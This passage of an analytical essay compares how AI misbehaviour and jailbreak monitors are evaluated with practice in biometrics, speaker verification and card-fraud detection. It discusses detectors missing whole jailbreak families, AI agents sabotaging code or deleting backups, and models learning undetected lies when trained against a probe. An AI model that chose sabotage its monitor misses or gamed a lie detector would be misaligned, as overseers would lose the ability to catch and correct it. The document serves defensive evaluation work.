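By the biometric rule, MTK on Llama-3 has an APCER of 99.8%, because it missed 499 of the 500 prompts from one family, SAA. This failure is hard to see in the average because MTK's mean detection rate on the other eleven families was 81%. Llama-3 has the best average in the table and the worst result for a single family. The rule requires that the same attacker could use any of the attacks, which is reasonable to assume here because all twelve families consist of published prompts that anyone can copy.

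The 500 SAA prompts share the same underlying request, so the results on them might reflect a quirk of that request instead of a weakness to the attack. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built another set with 850 different requests, of which MTK on Llama-3 detected 0.7%.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.918 can still miss almost every bad case, because a small share of harmless cases can score higher than nearly all the bad ones, as in the invented example of 1,000 conversations. Lowering the threshold slightly may then greatly increase detection. On Llama-2, where the AUROC for SAA was 0.942, detection rose from 11% to 100% as the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

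The weakness on Llama-3 was not visible with the Dolly threshold. With that threshold, MTK detected 93.3% of attacks on average over the twelve families. Missing one family completely would have limited the average to 91.7%, so MTK must have caught at least a fifth of the SAA prompts. It caught them because it was also flagging more than twice the intended 5% of harmless prompts. A paper that reported only the average and the intended 5% would have made the detector look excellent.

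The other detectors had gaps too. In 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and language model, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of 0.85 or higher but a detection rate below 20%. When Tehabsim and colleagues allowed only 1% false alarms, no internal detector had an average detection rate above 41.6% across the families.

### Repairing the worst case

Looking at the worst attack family instead of the average can change which detectors to combine. On Llama-3, the check for improbable text caught every SAA prompt at its strict setting, with 1.0% false alarms, though its average detection rate of 16% makes it look nearly useless. Counting an alarm from either that check or MTK would raise the lowest detection rate for any of the twelve families from 0.2% to at least 40.5%. The combined false-alarm rate would be at most 4.2%, within the original 5% limit. This calculation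 uses only published prompts, and an attacker who knew about the text check might find a way around it.

Another approach is to give the detector examples of the attack it misses. MTK compares prompts with a bank of 1,600 examples, half of them harmful. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the harmful examples with ones resembling SAA attacks, then set the threshold again. The figures below are averages over three versions of the bank.

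| Language model | SAA detection, before and after | Mean detection of the other eleven families, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% → 70.6% | 61.0% → 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% → 100% | 78.5% → 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% → 32.4% | 47.2% → 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% → 100% | 56.3% → 49.2% |

On three of the models, the repair worked but made results on the other families moderately worse. On Mistral, it made all results worse. Replacing the new examples with ordinary harmful prompts did not help with SAA on any model, so the improvement on those three models came from the content of the new examples. A developer who adds examples of a newly discovered attack should test all the old families again, because a gain on the new attack may hide a loss on the old ones.

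Results can also vary with the random choice of examples. When Tehabsim and colleagues drew different examples at random and kept the test prompts the same, detection for SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. In every run they evaluated, at least one family with 50 or more prompts had a detection rate below 20%. A published detection rate for a single family may therefore reflect a lucky or unlucky draw, but detection seems to be poor for at least one family whichever examples are drawn.

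Tehabsim and colleagues studied four small, old language models, with seven or eight billion parameters and release dates in 2023 or 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to monitors on current models. The attackers did not adapt to the detectors, and attackers who did would probably get more attacks through. But a missed prompt does not always cause harm. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that an automated judge had labelled harmful, only three met a stricter test of whether someone could act on them.

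In biometrics, a fake face has to get past the attack detector and also match the victim closely enough to be accepted. The standard defines a separate error rate for the full system, which is the share of attacks with one species that succeed at both. For a language model, the equivalent would be the share of jailbreaks in a family that escape the monitor and also produce a harmful answer. Suppose a monitor misses every prompt in one family, but only 1% of them produce a harmful answer. It misses 40% of the prompts in another family, and 30% of those it misses produce a harmful answer. The second family is more dangerous even though the monitor detects it more often, because 12% of its attempts succeed, compared with 1% for the first.

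### Attacks without a fixed catalogue

The biometric rule is hard to apply to language models mainly because there is no complete list of ways to attack them. Biometrics has the same problem. The standard estimates that small changes in the thickness, moisture or age of a fake fingerprint could define tens of thousands of attack species. Testing them would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the results would not apply to the next new material. But someone has to make a fake finger and bring it to a sensor, whereas a program can write and submit thousands of new prompts in an hour.

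The boundaries between attack families are also less clear, and the worst result depends on where testers draw them. Three of the twelve families in *Beyond AUROC* use the same method and differ only in which language model wrote the prompts. On Llama-2, MTK detected 74%, 68% and 24% of the prompts in these three families. A single family combining them would have a detection rate of 53%. If testers kept dividing families, each missed prompt would eventually become its own family with a detection rate of 0%. Testers should therefore define the families before they see the results.

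Adding attack families to a test can lower the worst detection rate but never raise it, so a rule that rewards a high worst-case rate could discourage thorough testing. Developers could avoid this by comparing monitors on the same list of families and reporting results for newly found families separately. Even then, a monitor could do worse on an untested family than on any tested one. If a thirteenth family came from the same source as the first twelve, it would have a one in 13 chance of being harder to detect than all of them. The chance is higher if its inventor was trying to defeat the monitor.

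The idea of attack potential may be easier to transfer than a catalogue. Testers could report the worst result for each of three groups: people who copy published prompts, people who write their own, and people who can run an automated search against the monitor. *Beyond AUROC* covers only the first group. The results would then reflect the effort each attack requires, so a monitor that only a well-funded expert can defeat would not get the same score as one that a novice can defeat.

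Whether the worst case is the right measure also depends on who or what chooses the method. If an AI agent cheats in whatever way its training rewarded, an average weighted by how often each kind of cheating occurs describes the monitor's performance well. If an AI system knows which kinds of sabotage its monitor misses and chooses among them, the worst case is the better measure, as it is for the attacker who knows about the tenth species.

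AI safety has already worked out part of the biometric rule. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the detection rate for each family at a strict false-alarm rate, and credit earlier security research for emphasising low false-alarm rates. But they still summarise each detector by its mean over the families instead of its lowest rate, and do not sort attacks by the effort required. Changing both would take little work, since anyone with results for each family can already find the lowest rate.

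## Speech: calibrated scores and enough test trials

Speaker verification means checking whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be. A bank can use it instead of a password when customers call. NIST (2006) defined the task as deciding whether a specified person is speaking in a given recording, and by then NIST had been testing systems on it for ten years. Detecting synthetic speech is the separate task of deciding whether a recording comes from a person or from software that imitates one.

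Researchers in both areas compare their systems in shared tests. In NIST's evaluations, each trial compares a recording with one claimed speaker. Each group receives the recordings without the answers and returns a score and an accept-or-reject decision for every trial. Because the groups must decide before seeing the answers, they can't pick the threshold that turns out to work best. ASVspoof, a series of challenges on synthetic speech, lets participants train their systems on one set of attacks and tests those systems on others. According to *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), the 2019 edition used 19 methods of imitating speech in clean conditions. The latest edition, ASVspoof 5, has recordings from about 2,000 speakers and, for the first time, includes attacks altered to fool the detectors.

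A speaker verification system detects the claimed speaker, so a miss locks out a customer and a false alarm lets in an impostor. An AI monitor detects misbehaviour, and a miss is usually more dangerous than a false alarm. The same formulas apply to both, and the examples below use them for monitors.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

NIST's main measure is the *detection cost function*, which Brümmer and de Villiers (2011), in *The BOSARIS Toolkit*, give as:

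cost per case = *p* × *C*miss × *P*miss + (1 − *p*) × *C*fa × *P*fa

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of cases that are bad where the detector will be used. *C*miss and *C*fa are the costs of a miss and a false alarm, *P*miss is the share of bad cases missed, and *P*fa is the share of harmless cases flagged. The test can have a different share of bad cases, so half of the test cases can be bad even if *p* is 1 in 10,000.

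Suppose a monitor has two settings. The lenient setting catches 90% of bad cases and flags 1% of harmless ones, while the strict setting catches 70% of bad cases and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Suppose also that a miss does as much harm as 1,000 false alarms. The table gives the total harm over a million cases, measured in false alarms.

| | Base rate 1 in 10,000 | Base rate 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
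| Lenient setting | 20,000 | 11,000 |
| Strict setting | 31,000 | 4,000 |
| No monitor | 100,000 | 10,000 |

The lenient setting is better at the higher base rate, but it is worse overall than having no monitor at the lower base rate, even though it catches nine in ten bad cases.

Papers on AI monitors more often start from a round false-alarm rate, such as 1% or 5%. That makes sense if a team can review only a limited number of alarms, and it avoids having to estimate how harmful sabotage would be. The function also assumes that the harms from separate mistakes add up, which isn't always true. When Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues used a lie detector during training, each undetected lie tended to earn a higher reward than the honest answer. Misses during training can teach a model to lie more often, so the harm from one miss depends on how many others there are.

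### Ranking and calibration

To choose a threshold based on how harmful misses and false alarms are, a developer has to know how strong the evidence behind a score is. Even if a probe always scores bad cases higher than harmless ones, the developer can't tell from a raw score of 4 whether an alarm is justified.

Speech researchers solve this by converting each score into a *log-likelihood ratio*:

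ℓ = ln [ P(score, if the case is bad) / P(score, if the case is harmless) ]

They fit the conversion on cases whose answers they know, often with logistic regression. If ℓ is 0, the score is no evidence either way. If ℓ is 2.3, the score is ten times as likely to come from a bad case as from a harmless one. The cheapest policy is then to raise an alarm whenever

ℓ ≥ ln [ (*C*fa × (1 − *p*)) / (*C*miss × *p*) ]

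With a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a miss 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is ln(0.9999 / 0.1), or about 2.3. A case exactly at the threshold has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being bad, so checking it and not checking it have the same expected harm.

If the base rate falls to 1 in 100,000, the threshold rises to 4.6, and nobody has to retrain the detector. NIST made a larger change in 2010, when its new error weights and base rate raised the implied threshold from about 2.3 to 6.9. Brümmer and de Villiers recall that participants at first did not know how to calibrate their systems.

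The formula also works in reverse, so a team can use its threshold and the base rate to calculate how many false alarms it is treating as equal to one miss. If the threshold is ℓ = 2.3 and the base rate is 1 in 100,000, the team is acting as if one miss were as bad as 10,000 false alarms. Setting a threshold implies such a ratio even if the team prefers not to state one, and the team may want to check whether it agrees with the result.

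Many probes output a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability, but the number depends on the mix of cases in the training data. Half of the dataset in *Telling FIBS* is deceptive. Even if a probe trained on such data is perfectly calibrated, an output of 0.99 means a 99% chance of deception only where half of all cases are deceptive. Where 1 in 10,000 cases is deceptive, the same output means a chance of about 1%.

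Brümmer and du Preez (2006), in *Application-independent evaluation of speaker detection*, proposed a measure that separates how well a score ranks cases from how well it is calibrated. It is now known as the *likelihood-ratio cost*:

*C*llr = ½ × [ average of log₂(1 + e^−ℓ) over bad cases + average of log₂(1 + e^ℓ) over harmless cases ]

A perfect detector scores 0. A detector that outputs ℓ = 0 for everything scores 1, so any score above 1 is worse than no information. The measure amounts to an expected loss over a range of applications with different error penalties and base rates. Researchers split a detector's score by finding the lowest value that any rescaling of its outputs could achieve while keeping the cases in the same order. That value reflects poor ranking, and the remainder reflects poor calibration.

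Suppose a detector gives every bad case ℓ = 6 and every harmless case ℓ = 2. It ranks the cases perfectly, so its AUROC is 1. Its likelihood-ratio cost is 1.54, all of it due to poor calibration, because a score of 2 marks every harmless case as probably bad. Subtracting 4 from each score would reduce the likelihood-ratio cost to 0.18 and leave the AUROC unchanged.

### A good ranking with a bad threshold

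Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, found a real case of this kind in a leading detector of synthetic speech trained on ASVspoof 2019. On that benchmark, its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common, was 0.21%. On In-the-Wild, a collection of recordings from outside the benchmark, it was 11.2%, which is worse but perhaps still usable. But calculating an equal error rate requires the correct labels for the test data, because they are used to set the threshold. With the threshold from ASVspoof, the detector missed only 0.3% of the fakes in In-the-Wild but rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech.

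Zhou and Wang also prove that rescaling the scores without changing their order cannot change the equal error rate, because each threshold on the new scores divides the recordings in the same way as some threshold on the old ones. Such rescaling does not change AUROC either. Researchers therefore cannot use either figure to detect poor calibration or to confirm that it has been corrected.

They tried seven corrections that need no labelled recordings. One treats the top quarter of scores as genuine speech and the bottom quarter as fake, then recalibrates. On In-the-Wild, it reduced the average of the two error rates from 39.5% to 24.4%. On part of ASVspoof 2021, it made the detector accept everything, because it assumes a roughly even mix of genuine and fake speech and 96% of those recordings are fake.

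Another correction came from speaker verification, where researchers adjust each score by comparing it with scores for similar recordings, all from impostors. In Zhou and Wang's unlabelled data, the comparison recordings included both genuine and fake speech, so the adjustment removed much of the difference the detector was supposed to find. The equal error rate rose from 11.2% to 60.2%, which is worse than guessing. Since a standard method failed this badly when moved between two branches of speech research, anyone who applies one to AI monitors should expect similar trouble.

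Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues use an adjustment with a similar purpose. They ask the AI agent a question, such as whether it did anything the user had not asked for, and read the probe once with the answer "Yes" filled in and once with "No". Subtracting one reading from the other gives the score and removes bias caused by the context. Because both readings use the same transcript, the score does not depend on a comparison set that could distort it.

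Their main results are AUROCs and detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate. For the detection rates, they set the threshold so that it flags 1% of the harmless steps in the test itself. NIST reports a comparable figure, the lowest detection cost that any threshold could have achieved, but only as a secondary measure. This figure shows how well a detector could do with the right threshold, while NIST's main measure also depends on whether the detector's developers found that threshold.

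Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues did measure false alarms on new data, which is close to what Zhou and Wang recommend. For models with more than a billion parameters, a detector set to catch 90% of lies flagged fewer than 3% of truthful answers on familiar data. When they trained the detector on a different dataset, it flagged more than 30% of truthful answers for the Qwen models. They conclude that the training data must cover the situations where the detector will operate.

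AI researchers can also learn about calibration from machine learning, which has its own methods. The harder problem is that calibration needs examples of both harmless and bad cases. A developer can run the monitor on harmless traffic to measure its scores. But the scores of bad cases depend on which methods attackers will use, as they did for the jailbreak families, so a likelihood ratio fitted to last year's attacks may be badly wrong for new ones.

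### Thirty errors

George Doddington, a speech researcher who worked on the NIST evaluations, proposed a rule for how large a test should be. According to *Biometric Testing Best Practices, Version 2.01*, the test must produce at least 30 errors to give 90% confidence that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured rate.

The rule follows from the variation in random counts. If errors are rare and independent, a count that averages 30 has a standard deviation of about √30, or 5.5. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations either way, which is 9 errors, or 30% of 30. The number of harmless trials needed is therefore 30 divided by the false-alarm rate:

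| False-alarm rate | Harmless trials needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 600 |
| 1% | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 110,000 | 3.3 million |

The last row is the limit from the earlier example of sabotage in one run in 100,000.

A detector that makes no errors in a test may still have an error rate above zero. By the related rule of 3, the 95% upper limit on that rate after *N* trials without an error is about 3/*N*. A monitor that raises no alarm in 300 harmless conversations could still have a false-alarm rate of 1%.

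Brümmer and de Villiers apply the rule of 30 to both kinds of error, and to both the data for setting the threshold and the data for testing it. They say NIST underestimated how many trials its 2010 evaluation needed. Their own team had too few false alarms when preparing for that evaluation, so it made more trials by pairing recordings with other speakers' voice models. The number of these pairs grows with the square of the number of speakers.

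AI developers can't multiply conversations in this way, but large companies have plenty of ordinary traffic, nearly all of it presumably harmless. They are more likely to run short of harmful examples. To observe 30 misses from a monitor that catches 99% of sabotage, a team would need about 3,000 cases of sabotage.

The tests of AI monitors described so far are often smaller than the rule requires. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds with 200 harmless prompts, which should produce only about 10 false alarms at the intended 5% rate. Schirmer and colleagues' method guarantees its limit only on average. So a monitor aimed at 5% using one set of 99 harmless conversations could easily have a true false-alarm rate anywhere from 2% to 9%. Gao's minimum of 40 bad cases is a safeguard similar to the rule.

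*Telling FIBS* is harder to assess. It uses 700 test episodes from SHADE-Arena, a collection of tasks in which an agent may pursue a hidden goal, and some of the episodes contain sabotage. If all 700 were harmless and each counted once, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean only seven false alarms. But the paper scores every step of an episode, so the number of flagged steps may well exceed 30. Steps in the same episode resemble one another, so ten false alarms in one episode are not ten independent errors. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues account for this by resampling whole episodes when they calculate their margins of error.

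Wrong labels also limit how low a false-alarm rate a test can confirm, and adding more cases doesn't remove this limit. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their training data are wrong. If a test set had the same error rate, a perfect detector would appear to have a false-alarm rate of about 0.74%, so the test couldn't confirm a rate of 0.1%.

### Sheep, goats, lambs and wolves

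Errors also cluster by speaker. In *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves*, Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998) named four types of speaker after animals. Systems handle *sheep* well. *Goats* are hard to recognise and cause many of the misses. *Lambs* are easy to imitate, and *wolves* are good at imitating others, so both cause false alarms.

The study used results from NIST's 1998 evaluation. To exclude other causes, such as different handsets, it covered only women whose recordings appeared to come from one type of microphone. Statistical tests showed that scores depended on the speaker in all three troublesome ways. The speakers did not fall into separate classes, so everyone is probably goatish, lambish or wolfish to some degree.

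The study's best-known figure is that the most goat-like quarter of speakers caused 75% of the misses. This figure is less reliable than the tests behind it. The data contain only 535 trials in which the speaker was the person the system expected, and the stated miss rate of 1% implies only about five misses. Doddington and colleagues also ranked the speakers by their scores in the same data that produced the misses, which would make the misses look concentrated even if the speakers didn't differ. By the rule of 30, we can't tell whether the true share is nearer 50% or 90%.

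The paper cites a more practically important result from the previous year's evaluation, in which the false-alarm rate at the same miss rate varied by a factor of nine across different random groups of speakers. A test with thousands of trials can therefore be misleading if the trials come from too few people.

In AI monitoring, the equivalents of speakers are users, tasks and prompt templates. A vaccine researcher may trigger a monitor for biological misuse every day, while most users never do. Suppose that 1% of users have a false-alarm rate of 9%, and the rest have a rate of 0.01%. If everyone uses the system equally, the average rate is low, at about 0.1%, but nine in ten false alarms affect that 1% of users.

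Clustering also reduces the effective size of a test. If each user contributes *m* conversations and the correlation between outcomes for the same user is ρ, the effective number of conversations is the actual number divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. For example, if a developer tests a monitor on 30,000 harmless conversations, 100 from each of 300 users, and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 10.9. The test is then as informative as about 2,750 independent conversations, less than a tenth of what the rule of 30 requires for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

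The 700 SHADE-Arena episodes in *Telling FIBS* come from 14 scenarios, an average of 50 per scenario. Resampling the episodes shows how much the results might change if the agents repeated those scenarios, but not if they were given 14 new ones. The paper's other test, on BashArena, is stronger in this respect because its 3,140 episodes come from 628 tasks. For both tests, the researchers could use their existing data to count false alarms by scenario or task.

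### Detectors that listened for silence

Even a large test with a well-chosen threshold can measure the wrong thing. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* that genuine recordings in ASVspoof 2019 tend to have longer silences at the start and end than the fakes. Designers of speech software usually avoid such silences and often trim them from training recordings, so the software's output has little silence around the words.

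The researchers trained a small neural network on a single number, the length of the silence at the start. Its equal error rate was 15.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. The same approach also worked on the 2021 data, with equal error rates of 17% to 20%. They then trained four more powerful detectors with and without the silences:

| Detector | Equal error rate with silences | Equal error rate with silences trimmed |
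|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5.9% | 27.2% |
| CNN | 7.5% | 26.3% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 27.3% |
| RawNet2, an official baseline for ASVspoof 2021 | 3.6% | 15.5% |

Without silences, the ResNet, CNN and LSTM did worse than the small network whose only input was the length of the silence. When the researchers trained an LSTM on the original recordings and trimmed the silences only from the test recordings, its equal error rate rose from 7.4% to 35.3%.

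Only part of this increase is evidence that the detectors had learned a flaw in the dataset. A real pause contains faint background noise, which software may imitate badly, so a detector can legitimately use that noise. Trimming removes this legitimate evidence along with the misleading length. But background noise cannot explain the result for length alone, and an attacker could defeat a detector that relied on length by adding a second of silence. This is the same kind of flaw as in the network recording, where counting packets was enough.

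*Telling FIBS* takes precautions against these shortcuts. Its dataset is balanced so that transcript length and message count don't reveal the answer. It also mixes text the model wrote with text from elsewhere, because a probe might otherwise learn to tell those apart. Some AI safety researchers therefore already know the general lesson, whether or not they learned it from speech. A test like the one with silence would still be useful, because a team can control only for the shortcuts it has thought of.

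### Recordings from outside the benchmark

Newer results confirm that success on ASVspoof 2019 does not carry over well to other synthetic speech. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper about a company's own detector, collects equal error rates of roughly 19% to 39% for detectors trained on that benchmark and tested on newer datasets. One design had an equal error rate of 23.8% on the SpeechFake dataset after training on ASVspoof 2019, and 3.5% after training on SpeechFake itself. According to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026), the AUROC of leading audio detectors fell by about half on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a set of fakes that people had encountered online.

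Better detectors lose less accuracy on unfamiliar data. *DetectZoo* (2026) tested large models that were pretrained on large amounts of speech and then trained to detect fakes. Two of them had equal error rates of 7.2% and 11.8% on an unfamiliar dataset. In ASVspoof 5, which deliberately uses attacks that are new to the detectors, the best system had a rate of 2.6%, compared with 29.1% for a baseline, though the best system competed in the category that allows extra training data. Some detectors can therefore do fairly well on unfamiliar fakes, but a near-zero error rate on an old benchmark is a poor guide to which ones will.

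A detector's accuracy depends heavily on its training data. *DeepFense* (2026) reports that detectors trained on one Chinese dataset had an average equal error rate of 50.8% across all its test sets, no better than guessing. They did just as badly on other Chinese recordings. Detectors trained only on Spanish recordings averaged 25.2%, and did about as well on English and multilingual recordings. The paper attributes the failure to differences in how the fakes were made, not to language.

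Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues got a similar result with lie detectors. They trained some detectors on answers written mostly by leading commercial models, then applied them to a smaller model's own answers. Although the topics and questions were the same, at strict settings a detector for a model with eight billion parameters flagged more than half of the truthful answers. A developer who wants varied training data for a monitor should probably vary how the bad examples are produced before varying their subject.

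### Judging a detector by what it prevents

A detector can also classify every recording correctly without preventing any fraud. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, argue that researchers who want to stop fraud should test whole interactions instead of separate clips. In one case they describe, someone pretended to be a Ferrari executive on a call, and the recipient stopped the fraud without needing to analyse the audio, by asking a question only the real executive could have answered.

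They propose four measures:

- The *attack prevention rate* is the share of attacks in which the victim does not carry out the harmful action. An alarm that comes after the money has gone earns no credit.
- The *benign pass-through rate* is the share of legitimate interactions that continue without unnecessary interruption.
- *Precision* is the share of interventions that respond to real attacks, at a stated base rate.
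- The *decision margin* is the time between the intervention and the moment when the victim can complete the harmful action.

In their example, a defence prevents 90% of attacks and lets 99% of legitimate interactions through. If 100 of 100,000 interactions are attacks, it stops 90 attacks and interrupts 999 legitimate interactions, so its precision is 8.3%. Whether that is acceptable depends on the interruption, since a return call before a large transfer is a minor nuisance but blocking ordinary calls would be a serious one.

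Some attacks fail without any defence, so Ho and colleagues recommend also running the same scenarios without one and subtracting the share of attacks that fail there from the share that fail with the defence. They have not built a benchmark or shown that the warning signs they suggest, such as urgency and resistance to checks, work better than analysing the recording.

The proposal suits AI agents well, because an agent's actions have a clear order and some are irreversible. *Telling FIBS* counts every step from the start of the sabotage onwards as a bad case, so an alarm just before an agent deletes a backup and an alarm three steps later both improve the detection rate, although only the first comes in time to save the backup. Researchers with such transcripts could mark the step that completes the harm and report how often the first alarm comes before it.

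They would also need runs without a monitor. Suppose 40 of 100 sabotage attempts fail without a monitor because the agent makes a mistake, and 85 of 100 fail when a monitor can halt the agent. The monitor then raises the failure rate by 45 percentage points, not 85. This effect is harder to calculate when a model misleads a user over a long conversation, because the harm may not occur at a single moment.

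## Fraud analytics: learning when only flagged cases are checked

Speech researchers test their detectors on recordings whose origin they know, but a card company learns that a payment was fraudulent only if an investigator checks it or the cardholder complains. Investigators can check very few payments. AI developers are in much the same position once a monitor is running on real traffic.

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe how such a system works, based on the one their industrial partner uses every day. It has five layers:

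1. The terminal checks the PIN, the card's status, the balance and the spending limit.
2. Blocking rules refuse payments that look clearly fraudulent. They have to be fast and very precise, because each mistake turns away a genuine customer.
3. Scoring rules, which investigators write by hand, give a suspicion score to payments that have gone through. A rule might give a high score to a payment made less than an hour after one on another continent.
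4. A statistical model combines many features, such as the cardholder's usual spending, into an estimated probability of fraud.
5. Investigators call the cardholders about the most suspicious payments, and block any card that a fraudster has used.

The last three layers act after the payment has gone through, so they mainly prevent the next fraud on the same card.

The model is mainly used to rank payments. Bolton and Hand (2002), in *Statistical Fraud Detection*, point out that statistics alone can seldom prove fraud, so the aim should be a score that investigators can use to decide where to look first. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assume that investigators can check 100 cards a day, and judge a model by how many of those 100 turn out to be fraudulent. This keeps the workload constant, but the score needed for a check changes from day to day. When fraud surges, some payments go unchecked even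 though their scores would have been high enough for a check the day before.

### Labels that depend on the old model

A model learns from examples labelled "fraudulent" or "genuine", and these labels come from three sources. Investigators label the payments on the cards they check, usually within a day. Cardholders dispute other payments, sometimes weeks later. After a set period, perhaps a month, the company labels all undisputed payments "genuine". Bolton and Hand warn that some of these are frauds, and that the company may never know how many.

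Investigators' labels depend on which payments the previous model flagged, so its blind spots can become permanent. Suppose criminals run two schemes of 100 payments each. The old model gives the first scheme high scores, and investigators confirm 90 of its payments. It gives the second low scores, and they confirm only five. If nobody complains, the other 105 payments enter the training data as genuine. The data then label 90% of the first scheme's payments as fraud, but only 5% of the second's. The new model will therefore also give the second scheme low scores, and investigators will continue to overlook it.

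Cardholders' complaints can break this loop. If 80 of the second scheme's victims complain, the company ends up with 85 correct labels out of 100, although most arrive late. AI monitors often lack this safeguard. If an AI agent sabotages someone's code, that person may never find out, and someone who has been successfully deceived by a model has no reason to complain.

Money laundering is a closer comparison than card fraud, because there is no cardholder to notice it on a statement. According to Bolton and Hand, years may pass before anyone identifies a transfer as part of a laundering scheme. American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, so launderers began splitting larger sums into smaller deposits at several banks. Bolton and Hand mention the pessimistic view that only incompetent launderers get caught. If that is true, a model trained on known cases would learn only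 how incompetent launderers behave.

Late labels cause a separate problem. If complaints take a month to reach the training data, the only examples of a new fraud scheme in its first month will be those the existing system flagged. If the company counts a payment as genuine before the victim complains, the model may learn from the wrong label in the meantime.

Fraudsters also change their methods in response to the detector. Foster Provost, who had worked on fraud detection, wrote in a comment published with Bolton and Hand's review that a model starts becoming less effective as soon as a company starts using it. When phone companies began treating heavy use of a new account as suspicious, criminals paid their first few bills before running up large ones. When models learned the locations where people sold stolen phone calls, the sellers started working from vans. But Bolton and Hand note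 that new criminals who don't know about past detection methods keep arriving and repeating old tricks, so a company also has to keep its old detectors.

People who misuse AI systems can adapt in the same way. An AI model adapts to its monitor only if something connects the two, for instance if its developers reward it during training for answers that the monitor passes. In the earlier example, this kind of training led to lies that a probe missed.

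Outsiders can learn only part of what banks know about these problems. Bolton and Hand explain that describing detection methods publicly in detail would help criminals evade them, so companies keep their data to themselves and often censor their results. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues could not disclose any of their partner's blocking rules, so they printed an invented one. Dal Pozzolo's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Machine Learning for Credit Card Fraud Detection*, adds that the scarcity of public data leaves many questions about the best strategy unanswered. Banks may use methods that are missing from the literature, and the best published method may be worse than what they already have.

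### Separating quick labels from late ones

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues thought learning from the investigators' labels and learning from the late labels were two different problems. The investigators' labels are recent but cover only payments that looked suspicious. The late labels cover nearly all payments but may be out of date. The researchers therefore trained one model on each kind of label and averaged the two models' estimated probabilities of fraud.

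They tested this on two sets of online payments by European cardholders. One had 21.8 million payments from 2013 and early 2014, and the other had 54.8 million from 2014 and 2015. About 0.2% were fraudulent. The test imitated daily operation:

1. Each day, the system ranked all payments and sent the 100 most suspicious cards to the investigators.
2. The investigators' labels for recent payments on those cards became available the same day.
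3. Labels for all other payments became available after seven days.
4. The researchers retrained the models every day, using the last 15 days of investigators' labels and eight days of late ones.

They removed the card number from the data because a model could otherwise have learned to recognise cards already used for fraud. In practice, the company would have blocked those cards after the first detection.

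For comparison, they trained one model on both kinds of label together, and an ideal model that received the correct label of every payment from the past week without delay.

| Training labels | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked, 2013 data | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked, 2014–15 data | AUROC, 2014–15 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate models, averaged | 35 | 37 | 0.94 |
| Investigators' labels only | 32 | 32 | 0.87 |
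| All labels, without delay (ideal) | 25 | 30 | 0.96 |
| Both kinds pooled | 22 | 25 | 0.91 |
| Late labels only | 21 | 25 | 0.94 |

Averaging two models detected about 50% more fraudulent cards than training one model on the pooled labels. In the pooled data, the late labels greatly outnumber the investigators' labels, which therefore have little influence on the model.

The ideal model has the best AUROC in the table and the model trained only on the investigators' labels has the worst, yet the second model finds more fraudulent cards. AUROC measures how well a model ranks all payments, most of which are obviously harmless, but investigators check only those ranked most suspicious. Although their labels are therefore unrepresentative of payments overall, a model trained on them learns to tell frauds from genuine payments that resemble frauds. Some of the advantage may come from the longer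 period these labels covered, which was 15 days compared with seven for the ideal model.

We can estimate the effect of delay by comparing the ideal model with the one trained on late labels. They used similar amounts of data, but the ideal model's data were a week newer, and it found four or five more fraudulent cards per 100.

The evidence that fraud changes quickly is weaker than the paper suggests. In another test, with a 15-day delay, the researchers included a model they never retrained. On the 2014–15 data, it found 23 fraudulent cards per 100 over about ten months, compared with 24 for a model retrained daily on late labels and 38 for the two separate models. On the 2013 data, the figures were 20, 24 and 38. Daily retraining on late labels helped a little, and adding the investigators' recent labels helped far more.

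Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tried a standard correction for unrepresentative data, which gives more weight to the kinds of cases that investigators rarely check. Applied to the investigators' labels, it lowered the number of fraudulent cards found from 32 per 100 to about 26. Investigators are more likely to check payments that resemble fraud, so the correction gives the least weight to the most informative examples. The weighted version also used a different kind of decision tree, which may account for some of the drop. The correction did work when the researchers selected payments at random from those above €500, a rule that does not depend on whether a payment is fraudulent.

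These results come from one company's data. The study also extends the same group's earlier paper, *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015), so the two are not independent. Frauds that neither the company nor the cardholder noticed presumably count as genuine transactions in both training and testing.

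An AI developer could run the same comparison, using reviewers' verdicts on recent alarms as the quick labels and a broad set of older transcripts in place of the late labels. None of the papers on AI monitors discussed so far makes this comparison, so the finding about handling the two sets separately may be one that AI safety lacks. It may not transfer, because many AI developers would have to fill the second set with staged misbehaviour, which can differ from real misbehaviour by more than a few weeks' drift.

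### Scores from a thinned training set

When only 0.2% of cases are bad, training on every case is slow, and many methods learn little about the bad ones. Developers therefore often keep every bad case and discard most of the harmless ones. Each decision tree in the experiment above used all the frauds in its training data and an equal number of randomly chosen genuine payments. A model trained this way overestimates the chance of fraud, because fraud was much more common in the cases it learned from than in real traffic.

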